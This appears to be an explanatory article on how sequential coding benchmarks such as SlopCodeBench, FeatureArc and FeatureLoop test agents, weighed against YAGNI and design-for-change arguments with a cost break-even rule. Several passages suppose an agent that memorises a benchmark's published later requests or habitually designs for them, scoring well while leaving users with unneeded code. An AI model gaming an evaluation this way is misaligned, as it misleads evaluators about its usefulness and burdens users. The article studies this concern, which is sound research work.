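# Overfitting to Predictable Requirement Changes in Sequential Coding Benchmarks

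## How a sequential coding benchmark works

A sequential coding benchmark tests an AI agent by having it write a program from an initial specification and then extend its own code in response to further requests. The agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and trying out its code. Each step, called a checkpoint, consists of a request, the agent's work on it and the automatic tests that follow. A task's change schedule is its ordered list of requests.

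Real software keeps changing after its first release, so researchers build these benchmarks to find out whether agents write code that can accommodate later changes. Someone has to choose those changes, and if the choices follow a pattern, an agent may end up designing for the pattern. In machine learning, a system overfits when it fits the peculiarities of its training data and does worse elsewhere. Similarly, change overfitting means designing for the changes a benchmark usually makes, in a way that helps on that benchmark but hurts where changes differ. Such an agent could score well and leave its users with code they do not need. No published experiment appears to have shown an agent doing this, and the concern is based on how the tests work.

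### What a single request leaves out

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a single task. SWE-bench, the best known, provides a codebase written by people and an issue, which is a bug report or feature request from the project's public tracker. It then runs tests on the agent's change. Passing the tests shows that the change resolves the issue. The task ends there, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much work the next change would take.

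Two programs can pass the same tests but differ in how easy they are to extend. Suppose a search tool has to handle only Python files. One programmer writes Python-specific logic throughout the program, and another puts it behind a small interface that could accept other languages. If a later request adds JavaScript, the first program needs changes in many places, while the second needs a new module. If no such request arrives, the interface was unnecessary work.

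Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, measured such differences with a controlled comparison. They took tasks from existing benchmarks, removed the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only the cases where the agent's version restored the original behaviour, according to the tests, without already solving the benchmark's issue. An agent then tried to solve that issue twice, starting once from the human code and once from the agent code. Agents succeeded less often on agent code in 12 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of code complexity mostly did not explain the gap. It was most clearly associated with small differences in how the code validated input and handled errors, which the first round of tests had not caught.

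That detail fits other evidence that later failures come more from undetected mistakes than from poor structure. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same later tasks from the developers' code and from the agent's own earlier changes. Agents solved 5.6 points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. This disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests and the next task was still unsolved, with a difference of +2.7 points (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). The changes were small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' version, so the code's structure had little chance to affect the results. Even so, a low score on a sequential benchmark may reflect errors carried forward more than a design poorly suited to later changes.

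### One test from start to finish

*MaintainCoder* (2025) introduced an early test built on changing requirements, MaintainBench, by adding new requirements to existing programming exercises. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, make the agent live with its own decisions for longer. Their benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. (A version from March 2026 had 20 problems and 93 checkpoints.)

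One of the problems, code_search, shows the procedure. The agent starts with an empty folder. The first specification requires a command-line tool that takes a directory and a file of search rules and prints every match. The tool needs to read only Python files and support only exact text and regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns. Each rule may include a "languages" field, whose only permitted value at this point is "python". A programmer might guess from this field that later specifications will add other languages.

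The specification fixes the command's arguments and output format. The agent chooses the program's files, functions and classes. Orlanski and colleagues ban prescribed internal interfaces because a function signature would reveal part of the architecture that the benchmark is meant to judge. They also hide the tests. The agent works from the prose and a few examples, has up to two hours, and submits its program when it decides the work is done. The tests then run the command and compare its output with the expected output.

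At the second checkpoint the agent receives a request to support JavaScript and C++, together with the folder it left behind. It does not receive the earlier conversation. Each checkpoint runs in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the computing environment), and only the working folder survives from one to the next. Orlanski and colleagues write the rule as

yᵢ = π(xᵢ, yᵢ₋₁)

where π is the agent, xᵢ is the request at checkpoint i, yᵢ is the folder after that checkpoint, and y₀ is the empty folder. The new code depends on the new request and the old code. An agent that guessed at the first checkpoint that more languages were coming cannot carry the guess forward in memory. The guess helps later only if the agent put it into the files, and the obvious way to do that is to build for it.

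The third request adds patterns with placeholders that stand for any single element of code, so the tool now has to parse source files instead of treating them as plain text. The fourth adds finer selection rules and automatic fixes. The fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. According to Orlanski and colleagues, an agent that hard-codes Python in its first version faces rewrites at the second and fifth checkpoints that it could have avoided by starting with an extensible parser interface. The schedule therefore favours that design decision at two checkpoints.

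Every checkpoint has core tests for behaviour that the specification states or shows, and other tests for error handling and less obvious cases. From the second checkpoint on, it also has regression tests, which are all the tests from earlier checkpoints. The benchmark calculates three pass rates from these tests. The paper evaluates 15 agents, and the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page adds newer models.

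| Pass rate | What must pass at a checkpoint | Best in Orlanski and colleagues | Best on the Snorkel AI leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Every test, including regression tests | 14.8% (GPT 5.5) | 16.3% (GPT 6 Astra) |
| Isolated | Every test except regression tests | 28.1% (GPT 5.5) | 32.1% (GPT 5.6 Sol) |
| Core | The core tests only | 67.3% (Opus 4.6) | 74.0% (Opus 5.5) |

A strict rate of 14.8% means 29 checkpoints out of 196. None of the 15 agents got through every checkpoint of even one problem.

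If the agent never fixes a bug from the second checkpoint, its code will fail the regression tests at the third, fourth and fifth, so the strict rate can fall sharply even if the later work is sound. The isolated rate removes that effect but is still far below the core rate, which means that agents often deliver the main behaviour and miss the edge cases. A low strict or isolated rate is not direct evidence of bad architecture.

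Results also get worse as a problem goes on. The core pass rate falls from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubles. The agents' early design decisions may contribute, since Orlanski and colleagues find that the code grows more tangled and repetitive. But later requests may also be harder in themselves. Pan and colleagues point out that in sequential benchmarks generally, a single run cannot separate the difficulty of a later task from the state of the existing code.

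### Where the follow-up requests come from

SlopCodeBench uses handwritten requests, some written from scratch and some inspired by popular software projects. One author drafted each problem and divided it into checkpoints, and at least one other reviewed it. The team threw out problems that did not meaningfully test design decisions or that leading agents could solve in one go. Writing the requests by hand lets the researchers aim each change at a decision the agent made earlier. But a small group of researchers chose the changes they considered revealing, so the selection is weak evidence of how often real users ask for such changes.

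*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes its requests from the histories of real projects. An automated pipeline searches each project's record of changes for successive changes that extend the same user-visible feature. It removes those changes from the finished code to recover a starting point, then turns each one into a request with its own tests. In one task, the agent adds a function that starts a run and returns its identifier, then a function that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and then support for file input. FeatureArc has 73 tasks in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go, with a total of 263 checkpoints, which it calls stages.

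The design differs from SlopCodeBench in ways that affect what it can measure. The agent starts inside an existing project and keeps one conversation for the whole task, so it can refer to its earlier reasoning. Each request comes with an interface contract that lists the names, signatures and error messages needed to use the new behaviour. The contract lets tests from the original project run on the agent's code, but it also settles some design decisions that SlopCodeBench leaves open. Hidden tests check both new and existing behaviour after every stage. The agent gets no feedback about failures, and the next stage starts from the code as the agent left it. At the end, a separate set of tests checks the complete feature.

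Across ten agents, 62.7% of attempts passed the first stage and 28.5% passed the test of the whole feature. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed the first stage in 83.6% of attempts and the whole-feature test in 49.3%. Success fell from 44.4% of attempts on two-stage tasks to 1.5% on tasks with five or more stages.

Part of this fall occurs because the pass rates of successive stages multiply. Agents that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one 70.1% of the time, so if 62.7% pass the first stage, about 31% would pass all three. Among attempts with no earlier failures, the pass rate showed no downward trend at later stages. Agents passed the tests for the next request's new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a passed stage, but 22.6% of the time after a failed one. FeatureArc therefore gives good evidence that errors accumulate, but little evidence that correct agent code becomes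 harder to extend.

A larger benchmark of the same type supports the same conclusion. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) mined 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 Python projects and gave the agent a new conversation for each request. On average, agents completed 95% of individual requests and 51% of the chains. When the earlier code had passed its checks, agents did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers' code, and the difference was within 4 points for every model.

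A third source is users' public feature requests. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks that each combine at least two public issues into one development goal. A task for the drawing program Excalidraw combines five issues in which users asked for faster creation of connected shapes, conversion of existing shapes, better arrows, blur effects and clipping masks. The requests are real, but the researchers filled in the details and arranged them into six stages.

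Before sending a later request, FeatureLoop's evaluator checks whether the behaviour already works, and if so it skips the request. An agent that built the behaviour early therefore needs fewer messages. Feng and colleagues also labelled which later requests an agent could have foreseen from the earlier ones.

Benchmark designers who want to reward good code design must choose the future changes, because any design makes only some changes easy. An interface for new languages makes it easy to add Rust but doesn't help with adding user accounts. An agent could learn which changes to expect by training on similar tasks. Code_search adds languages twice, and in the Snorkel AI catalogue both a workflow tool and a command server gain caching after their first version. The agent could also see the exact requests during training, since Orlanski and colleagues publish the full problems, and Harbor,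 which packages the benchmark as ready-to-run tasks, names the repository that holds the specifications, tests and reference solutions. It might then prepare for Rust at the first checkpoint and do better at the fifth. A user who only wanted to search Python files would have to maintain the same preparation without needing it, and the benchmark score would not distinguish this agent from one with good judgement.

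## What "you aren't gonna need it" forbids, and when building early pays

Long before AI agents wrote code, programmers argued about whether to build for changes that nobody had requested. The best-known rule against doing so is YAGNI, short for "you aren't gonna need it", which means that programmers should not build a capability before they need it. It comes from Extreme Programming, a method from the 1990s in which a team works in short cycles, tests constantly and lets the design grow with the requirements.

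The phrase comes from a conversation between Kent Beck, who created the method, and his colleague Chet Hendrickson. In Fowler's account in *Yagni* (2015), Hendrickson listed several capabilities that their system would soon need, and Beck answered each with "you aren't going to need it". In *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, Beck remembers a single proposal. Hendrickson wanted to build a more complicated version straight away because he expected a simple one to be insufficient within three weeks. Beck kept repeating "you aren't going to need it" until Hendrickson saw the point.

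In both versions, Hendrickson had good reasons to expect the need. Beck objected to the timing, and he still describes the rule as being about timing. He rejects using it as an excuse never to design, and considers building structure too late as risky as building it too soon.

### Three outcomes and four costs

Fowler explains the rule with an imaginary company that sells insurance to shipping businesses. Its software has separate components for pricing and sales, and the sales component is useless until the pricing exists. The team is adding storm risks to the pricing component. It knows that in six months it will also need to price piracy risks, which would take two months to build. It could build piracy pricing now, while it is already working on the pricing code. Under YAGNI, it should wait about four months to do that and start on the sales software for storm insurance instead.

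Suppose the team builds piracy pricing now. If a navy then wipes out the pirates, the team has wasted the cost of build, meaning all the analysis, programming and testing. If the company does start selling piracy insurance, the team may by then know its users and its code better and see that it built the feature the wrong way. It must then bear the cost of repair or keep working around the flaws.

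Fowler argues that building a feature early hurts the team in two ways even if the feature turns out exactly right. The storm insurance went on sale two months late, and the two months of lost revenue are the cost of delay. The piracy code also made the program more complicated while nobody was using it, which Fowler supposes adds a couple of weeks to the work on the sales component. He calls this extra work the cost of carry, and it recurs with every feature the team builds until piracy pricing comes into use or someone removes the code.

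| How the early feature turns out | Build | Delay | Carry | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs it | Wasted | Yes | Until someone removes it | No |
| Needed, but built the wrong way | Due later anyway | Yes | Until it comes into use | Yes |
| Needed and built the right way | Due later anyway | Yes | Until it comes into use | No |

Kohavi and colleagues analyzed Microsoft products and found that only a third of features improved the metrics they were designed to improve. From this, Fowler puts the odds that a feature built early is unnecessary at two thirds or more. But customers may request and use a feature that doesn't improve any metric, so the analysis doesn't show how often an expected request fails to arrive.

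### Abstractions count too

The same reasoning applies to abstractions. While writing the storm calculator, the team might add parameters so that the code could later handle piracy and other risks. Fowler advises against this, partly because the team won't know which abstraction it needs until it works on the second risk. Programmers use the term "speculative generality" for abstractions, parameters or extension points that serve no current requirement.

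XP123's *Speculative Generality*, an article on a site about Extreme Programming, describes a team that wrote an interface, an abstract class and a concrete class every time it needed one class, in case somebody later wanted to extend it. In another example, a developer spent three extra days adding the ability to select several items in a grid at once. Nobody needed the feature, and the extra code caused problems with ordinary selection.

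The article also questions the assumption that building two things together takes less work than building them in turn. The combined problem is bigger, and its difficulty may grow faster than its size. Finishing the simple version may also teach the programmer enough to make the addition easy. If the team later needs something different, it has to remove the unused part before building the right one. Even when the guess was good, the code can develop defects that nobody notices because nobody uses it. XP123 calculates that a team that always spends a third more time on each feature to cover future needs spends a quarter of its time on guesses.

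YAGNI works only if the code is easy to change, so Fowler allows refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. He encourages automated tests and other practices that make changes safe, and warns that following YAGNI without them does harm. The rule also doesn't apply to preparation that adds no complexity. For example, keeping error messages in one table instead of scattering them through the code takes almost no extra work and makes a later translation easier.

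To find such steps, Fowler asks developers to imagine the refactoring they would have to do if they needed the capability later. Often they realise that adding it later wouldn't take much more work than adding it now. Sometimes they notice a small change they could make now that would greatly reduce the later work.

These exemptions make it harder to judge from the code whether someone has violated YAGNI. In the code_search problem, the first specification asks only for Python. Keeping the Python-specific code in one module is just tidy coding, while adding a plug-in system with a single plug-in probably breaks the rule. Many designs fall between these two, and Fowler's test for them is whether the abstraction makes the code harder to understand for someone who has only the current requirements.

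He concedes that YAGNI sometimes leaves a team with a change that takes much more work than it would have earlier. He believes such cases are rare and that people remember them more easily than the work YAGNI saved them. This is his impression as a practitioner, and he offers no data for it.

### Whether cheap code retires the rule

In 2026 Beck published a reply to the argument that, if the purpose of YAGNI is to save programming effort, it should matter less now that AI agents can write code quickly and cheaply. An AI model wrote most of the text, and Beck posted it so that future models might learn the rule from it.

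According to the reply, the case against building structure early never depended on the cost of writing code, and it would hold even if code were free. A team that commits to a structure gives up the option of choosing a better one when it knows more. It also spends money sooner than necessary and postpones work that would bring in revenue. The post makes the stronger claim that even a correct guess leaves the team worse off than waiting.

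Beck calculated the value of waiting in a chapter of his 1999 book, available on InformIT as *Extreme Programming and the Economics of Software Development*. A feature costs $10 to build and will probably be worth about $15, so building it now gains $5. But its value could differ from that estimate by as much as 100%. If the team could still add the feature for $10 a year later, and the interest rate is 5%, the option to wait is worth $7.87. That is more than the $5 from building now because the team can drop the feature if it proves worthless.

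That figure matches the result of the Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to price an option on a share. The figure assumes that the feature will still cost $10 to build later. By the same formula, with Beck's level of uncertainty, waiting remains the better choice until the later cost reaches about $18.60. If the team instead knows for certain that the feature is worth $15, waiting is worth $5.49, which is 49 cents more than building now. The difference is a year's interest on the $10, and it disappears if the later cost rises above about $10.51.

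So Beck's claim about correct guesses is too strong. When a team knows what it will need, waiting resolves no uncertainty. The retrofit cost is the cost of adding a capability later to code that was not prepared for it, and if this is even slightly higher than the cost of building early, it can cancel the interest gained by waiting. Waiting can still be better if the early work would delay something more valuable, as in the insurance example. The claim is easier to defend for a guess that was uncertain at the time and happened to come true, because waiting may have been the better decision even though building early had the better result.

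### When adding it later costs much more

Some capabilities are very hard to add later. Plant's *YAGNI exceptions* lists several, including version numbers for protocols, file formats and APIs (the interfaces through which other programs use a system). If users run their own copies of the client software, developers can't update the clients and the server together. By the time they need a second version, it is too late to decide how old clients should recognise it. Similarly, if a database never recorded when each entry was created, a later update can't recover the dates.

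In *PAGNIs*, short for "probably are gonna need its", Willison (2021) makes a general exception to YAGNI for such cases. He argues that a developer should override YAGNI when adding something later would take so much more work that building it early is worth the risk, or when experience shows that building it early saves many times the effort it takes. He also cites Jacob Kaplan-Moss's list of basic security measures that are easy to take at the start of a project and get harder the longer a team delays them.

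Beck answers that saying a retrofit will be difficult is itself a prediction, so the argument for waiting still applies. That is only partly right for these examples, because the team has to predict whether anyone will ask for the missing dates but doesn't have to predict that they will be unrecoverable. Many of the exceptions are also small. A creation-date column adds so little complexity that Fowler's own exemption would probably cover it.

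Larger structural decisions are harder to excuse in this way. Boehm (2002), in *Get Ready for Agile Methods, with Care*, accepts that refactoring takes almost no effort for excellent developers working on small systems, and that YAGNI is low-risk there. For less skilled developers, refactoring takes more effort as the number of requirements grows. Boehm also cites an analysis of very large systems at the engineering company TRW, where 20% of the problems caused 80% of the rework. Most of those problems were what he calls architecture-breakers, which arose when a system's basic structure could not meet demands for performance, fault tolerance or security. Refactoring could not fix them.

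Boehm therefore ties the rule to predictability. Removing everything the current version doesn't use works well when nobody can foresee the requirements, but otherwise it throws away useful preparation and annoys customers who have explained their plans for the product and expect developers to take those plans seriously. He suggests that detailed planning works best when requirements change by roughly 1% a month. XP123 cites an estimate by the software researcher Capers Jones of more than 1.5% a month, which would put a typical project outside that range if the two figures measure the same thing.

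YAGNI also assumes that programmers will be allowed to refactor when they need to. In *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design*, Cai and Sullivan describe two engineers at a small company that earned its money by delivering a stream of enhancements to one large customer. The engineers believed their software's design was slowing them down and proposed restructuring it. Management refused because the work would interrupt the enhancements and nobody could estimate the benefit. A programmer who expects such a refusal has a reason to build the flexible version at the start, while there is time. An agent in SlopCodeBench doesn't need a manager's permission to restructure its code, although its time at each checkpoint is limited.

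### The case for designing for change

The strongest argument for preparing early is older than YAGNI. Parnas (1979) observed that engineers in other fields learned to anticipate changes, while programming students learned to write one program for one problem. He recommended treating a program as one of a family of versions that differ in predictable ways.

One of his examples closely resembles code_search. The designers of an operating system decided early that it would support three conversational languages, and programmers relied on that number in many parts of the code. The tables of error messages, for instance, had room for exactly three entries. Adding a fourth language would have meant rewriting much of the system. Reducing the number of languages to two was almost as hard, because recovering the unused table space would have required changing the same code.

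In Parnas's remedy, the designer identifies what is likely to change, puts each such item in a separate module, and designs the connections between modules to stay the same when the item changes. Other modules then don't depend on how many languages exist. He says this work has to come first, since "Flexibility cannot be an afterthought".

Parnas distinguished general software, which people can use in many situations without changing it, from flexible software, which programmers can easily change to suit a new situation. A television that accepts every country's signals is general, but few customers would pay for one. A flexible design lets the manufacturer produce a version for each country. In his scheme, the interface between modules should be general and the code behind it specialised, so he was not arguing for building everything early.

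Flexibility takes time to design, and Parnas would spend that time only when the designer expects to save at least as much on later changes. He also knew of no technique that prepares for changes nobody anticipates. For example, a watchmaker can easily replace the English names of the days with French ones, but would need a long redesign if the world adopted a ten-day week.

Later researchers tried to calculate what such flexibility is worth. Baldwin and Clark (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, treat each module as an option, because a designer can replace it with a better version and leave the rest alone. The value of a modular design is the total value of these options minus the cost of creating the modular structure. Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001), in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, applied this approach to a small indexing program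 that Parnas had used to compare designs. Their results agreed with his conclusions, but this is modest support because he had chosen the program to illustrate his point. Cai and Sullivan later found that Baldwin and Clark's model left out the cost of the further changes that replacing one module can force on others, which is a potentially serious gap.

Beck and the modularity researchers both appeal to options but give different advice. Beck keeps an option by not building, while Baldwin and Clark create options by putting effort into boundaries between modules. The two positions are compatible when a boundary makes many kinds of change easier. Beck accepts this himself. In his conference talk *Features Versus Futures* (2026), he argued that each new feature uses up options and that developers should restore them through better structure, tests and design.

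Simplicity and flexibility conflict when a boundary helps with only one kind of change, as an interface for adding programming languages does. Whether to build one depends on how likely that change is and how much extra work a wrong guess would cause, so a general preference for simplicity or flexibility isn't enough to decide.

### A break-even rule

Boehm recommends deciding how much to plan by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. The same method gives a simple rule for building early. Suppose a programmer is considering whether to build a capability now for a change that might arrive k steps later. Let

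- G be the cost of building it early,
- c be the cost of carry for each step,
- w be the cost of removing it if the guess was wrong,
- R be the retrofit cost, and
- p be the probability that the change arrives as guessed.

A programmer who builds early always pays G and the carry cost ck, and pays w only if the guess is wrong. One who waits pays R only if the change arrives. The expected costs are

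building early: G + ck + (1 − p)w

waiting: pR

Building early is cheaper when pR is greater than G + ck + (1 − p)w. Collecting the terms that contain p gives

p > (G + ck + w) / (R + w)

With G = 2, c = 0.2, k = 5, w = 1 and R = 5, the threshold is (2 + 1 + 1) / (5 + 1), or two thirds. If the change has a 90% chance of arriving, building early takes 3.1 units of work on average and waiting takes 4.5. If it has a 20% chance, building early takes 3.8 and waiting takes 1.0.

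A habit can be right in one setting and wrong in another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of a benchmark's search tools later have to support more languages, but only 20% of real users' tools do. An agent that always builds the language interface early saves 1.4 units per task on the benchmark but wastes 2.8 units per task for those users, even if its code and reasoning are identical in both settings. The habit would look even better on a benchmark whose score left out some of the drawbacks of building early.

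The threshold is sensitive to the costs, as a few variations on the example show.

| Variation on the example | Calculation | Chance needed for building early to pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 6 | 67% |
| Retrofit costs 20 instead of 5 | 4 / 21 | 19% |
| The change is 15 steps away instead of 5 | 6 / 6 | 100% |
| Building early costs half as much | 3 / 6 | 50% |
| Building early and retrofitting both cost half as much | 3 / 3.5 | 86% |

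Because the retrofit takes so much work, the threshold falls to 19%, which is why Plant and Willison can recommend preparing for needs that may never arise. Adding a creation date early also takes very little work, so with G = 0.1, a total carry cost of 0.05, w = 0.1 and R = 20, a chance of just over 1% is enough to justify it. The threshold rises when the change is further away. If the change is 15 steps away, the early work and its carry cost equal the retrofit, so building early saves nothing even if the change is certain.

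The last two rows bear on whether cheap code weakens YAGNI. Willison wrote in February 2026 that software companies used to treat programming time as so expensive that a feature had to earn back its development costs many times over. If AI made only the early work cheaper, programmers should build ahead more often. But an agent that can write an interface cheaply today can probably add one cheaply later. If the costs of building early and adding later both fall by half, while the costs of carrying and removing unused code stay the same, the threshold rises from 67% to 86%. Beck's conclusion still holds in this case, for a simpler reason than the one in his post. If carrying and removing code became cheaper in the same proportion, the threshold would not change.

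For simplicity, the rule treats every near miss as a wrong guess, although a programmer can often reuse part of a structure that is not quite right. It also assumes that any other request takes the same work whether or not the unused code is there, apart from the carry cost already counted. For an extension point instead of a complete feature, R should include only the extra work caused by not having the extension point.

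It also leaves out delay and discounting, two of the main arguments for waiting. If delaying other work to build early cost 1 unit, the threshold in the example would rise from 67% to 83%, and at 2 units it would reach 100%. Discounting matters less over short periods. If the retrofit were a year away, discounting its cost at 5% would raise the threshold only to about 69%.

Finally, the rule compares building now with waiting until the change arrives, but a programmer can also reconsider at each step. In code_search, an interface for several languages serves a current requirement from the second checkpoint on, so building it then doesn't violate YAGNI. The interface is then ready for the languages added at the fifth checkpoint. An agent that waited until the second checkpoint to build it would have to restructure its code once, while the program was still small.

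## When a later change can be predicted, and when predicting it is overfitting

The break-even rule depends on the chance that a change arrives as guessed, so a programmer has to estimate both whether anyone will ask for that kind of change and whether they will want it to behave as assumed. Suppose a programmer is 90% sure that users will want to export their reports but considers three file formats equally likely. An exporter built now for one of them has a 30% chance of being the right one. Code that keeps a report's contents separate from its layout would help with all three formats, so it has a 90% chance of being useful. A need can therefore be predictable enough to justify some preparation but not the finished feature.

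Wrong guesses about later changes also differ in how hard they are to undo. A team can delete an optional command that nobody uses, but it can't easily change a default setting or a file format once users' files and scripts depend on it.

### An audit of 147 later requirements

Feng and colleagues examined how far an agent could have predicted the later requests in their benchmark, FeatureLoop. The benchmark tests related behaviours together in sets called requirement groups. Across its tasks, 147 of these groups arrive after the first request, and almost every later request introduces exactly one.

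For each group, an annotator first read everything the agent would have known just before the request. Assuming the earlier work was correct, the annotator wrote down up to three directions the user might take next. The annotator then read the actual requirement and labelled it on eight scales. Three of them cover whether the need was foreseeable, whether the earlier information determined the exact behaviour, and how risky guessing would have been.

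Three coding agents did the first round of labelling in batches of 49. In the first batch, the earlier information and the actual requirement came in one packet, with instructions to read them in order. In the second, an indexing error put the requirement into nine packets that should have contained only the earlier information, so the annotator could see what it was supposed to predict. Feng and colleagues corrected the program that produced the packets, checked all 49, and had a fresh annotator make new predictions for the nine. In the third batch, the earlier information and the requirement came separately, and the annotator had to save its predictions before seeing the requirement.

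One author then reviewed all 147 groups. A further model-assisted check confirmed 134 and led to changes in 13. Nine of these recorded the replaced predictions, one fixed a formatting error, and three corrected the substance of a label.

| Question | Final labels and number of groups |
|---|---|
| Was the need foreseeable? | New direction: 43. Weakly suggested: 62. One of a few natural continuations: 31. Already entailed: 11. |
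| Was the exact behaviour clear in advance? | No, it depended on new information: 102. Several versions were plausible: 28. The key behaviour was clear: 13. Essentially all of it was clear: 4. |
| How risky was guessing? | Low or limited risk: 107. High risk: 40. |

The direction was foreseeable for 42 groups, the natural continuations and the entailed needs. For 17 of these, the earlier information also made the key behaviour clear. One of the 17 was high-risk to guess, but an agent could have built the other 16 (11% of all groups) early with the right behaviour and limited risk. Another 85 groups depended on a new direction or on information the user had not yet given. The earlier requests contained only weak hints of the remaining 20.

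A guess counted as high-risk if it would commit the software to a default, format, policy or shared behaviour that would be hard to change later. Eight of the 40 high-risk groups were also among the 42 with a foreseeable direction. In those eight, an agent could have roughly predicted the change and still had good reason to wait.

In the Excalidraw task, some later requests are easy to predict and others are hard. The first request adds a menu with options for creating a connected shape and for converting the selected shape into another type. These options need working behavior, so the audit labels the later requests for creating and converting shapes as already entailed. The earlier requests gave only weak support for predicting connectors that reroute when the user drags a shape, and the label for that request is the only one in the audit with low confidence. Nothing in the earlier requests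 suggested the second-to-last request, which was for blur effects.

Most of the 16 groups that an agent could safely have built early are of the same type as the menu options. In at least 13 of the 16, the labels show that the earlier delivery had a material gap or a blocked core use until the later behaviour was in place. So the audit supports finishing what the user has already asked for much more than it supports adding features the user might want next.

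These counts show how many of the requests that arrived had been foreseeable, but an agent deciding what to build also needs to know how many of the requests it can foresee will arrive. Suppose the annotators had listed three directions for every group, and each of the 42 foreseeable groups had matched one of its three. Then 42 of the 441 predictions, just under 10%, would have come true at the next request. Some of the others might have come true later, but an agent that built everything on such a list would have written a lot of unused code.

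The annotators also judged foreseeability after they had seen the requirement, and events often look more predictable in hindsight. Writing down predictions first reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The annotators were language models, so the labels may be more accurate about what a coding agent would foresee than about what a human programmer would.

FeatureLoop's tests recorded how often agents had built a behaviour before it was requested. Across 12 models, this happened in 24.6% of cases for the 16 groups that were safe to build early, and in 1.7% of cases for the 25 groups whose direction was foreseeable but whose behaviour could have taken several forms. For the 85 groups that needed a new direction or new information, it happened in 1 of 956 cases. Another 25 early passes came from the remaining 21 groups, nearly all of which had only weak hints. Some of those passes may be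 luck, since code written for one purpose can happen to pass a test for another.

One would expect this pattern from agents that read the requests and complete the obvious parts. Agents that had memorised the benchmark's later requests would probably have built more of the unforeseeable behaviour. But the tests detect only working behaviour, so they would have missed a plug-in system that an agent added for a feature it expected but never built. The result is therefore weak evidence about speculative generality.

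### Predicting from the task or from the benchmark

An agent can make the same guess from different evidence. It may predict from the task, because the request implies more than it states or because similar software usually grows in a certain way. The Excalidraw menu is an example. It may also predict from the benchmark, because the people who wrote it tend to ask for certain kinds of additions. After training on many such tasks, a model might expect any tool that reads one file format to need three, regardless of the request.

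One way to tell a reasonable prediction from overfitting is to imagine the same request coming from a user who has nothing to do with the benchmark. A menu option that does nothing would still be a sign of unfinished work, and experience with similar software would still help predict the next request, but the benchmark designers' habits would not.

Predicting from the benchmark does no harm if its changes resemble those that users request, because an agent trained on them would learn something true about software. The harm comes from differences between the benchmark's change distribution (how likely each kind of follow-up request is, given the requests so far) and that of real use.

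This can be written as a comparison. Let s be a simple design that meets the current request, and let d be a design that also prepares for something else. Let cost(d, f) be the total work that design d requires if the future requests turn out to be f, including the cost of carrying unused code. Let B be the benchmark's change distribution and U that of real use. Preparing gains on average in the benchmark if

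E_B[cost(s, f) − cost(d, f)] > 0

and loses on average in real use if

E_U[cost(s, f) − cost(d, f)] < 0

where E_B and E_U are averages over futures drawn from B and U. Change overfitting occurs when both conditions hold and the agent chose d because of the changes that the benchmark habitually makes.

The requirement about the agent's reason separates overfitting from coincidence. An agent might add interfaces everywhere because it learned to program from textbooks that recommend them. If the habit happens to suit a benchmark, the score overstates how useful the agent is, and users get the same unneeded code as they would from overfitting. But the benchmark didn't cause the habit, and changing the benchmark's requests wouldn't remove it. Because either cause could produce the same interface, a reader can't tell them apart from the code alone.

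A design that gains under both distributions is good foresight, even if the agent learned it from the benchmark, and one that loses under both is wasted work. A design can also lose on the benchmark but gain in real use, as version numbers in a file format do if no benchmark task involves files from an older version. An agent trained only on such tasks could learn to leave the version numbers out. This would also be change overfitting, with the roles of s and d reversed, so the problem includes too little preparation as well as too much.

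The second average has no meaning until someone specifies whose use counts. A researcher who needs a script for one afternoon and a company that will sell a product for ten years will make different follow-up requests, so the same habit could waste the researcher's time and save the company money.

Programmers complain about models that do better on benchmarks than in use. Orlanski, who leads the SlopCodeBench project, said in a January 2026 interview that such models get simple things wrong as soon as the work departs from the evaluation setting. In one of his examples, a model implemented only part of a specification and wrote no tests. These are one user's impressions of neglected work, and they don't show that models prepare for a benchmark's later requests.

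### How construction makes the changes more regular

The most basic regularity is that another request usually follows. SlopCodeBench problems have at least three checkpoints, so an agent that knows the benchmark can count on at least two more requests after the first. Overall, 160 of its 196 checkpoints are followed by another, as are 146 of 207 stages in FeatureLoop and 190 of 263 in FeatureArc, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues took from project histories. In all three benchmarks, the first request is always followed by another.

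For real software, the corresponding figure would be the share of new features that anyone later asks to change. FeatureArc doesn't provide this figure because it includes only features that developers later extended. Orlanski and colleagues sampled 13,667 changes from 473 public Python projects, but they used them to compare code quality over time and did not classify the purpose of each change. Boehm and XP123 cite monthly rates of requirement change, which measure how much changes but not which parts. A benchmark therefore overstates the chance of a next request compared with software that people sometimes leave alone, but the size of the overstatement is unknown.

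Authors also select for changes that matter to the design. Orlanski and colleagues discarded problems that did not meaningfully test design decisions, which makes sense for a benchmark about design. But this selection can greatly skew the distribution of changes. As an invented example, suppose early design decisions matter in one in ten candidate problems. If the authors keep all of those and only a tenth of the rest, early decisions will matter in 53% of the benchmark's problems. An agent that learned from these problems would greatly overestimate how often early structure helps.

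In the interview, Orlanski said the team wrote its problems by hand because changes in real projects usually include much that is unrelated to the feature of interest, and he wanted each problem to contain decisions with later consequences. An author therefore has to think from the start about where a problem is going. This gives the schedule a direction that a real series of requests may lack, since real users often don't know what they will want next.

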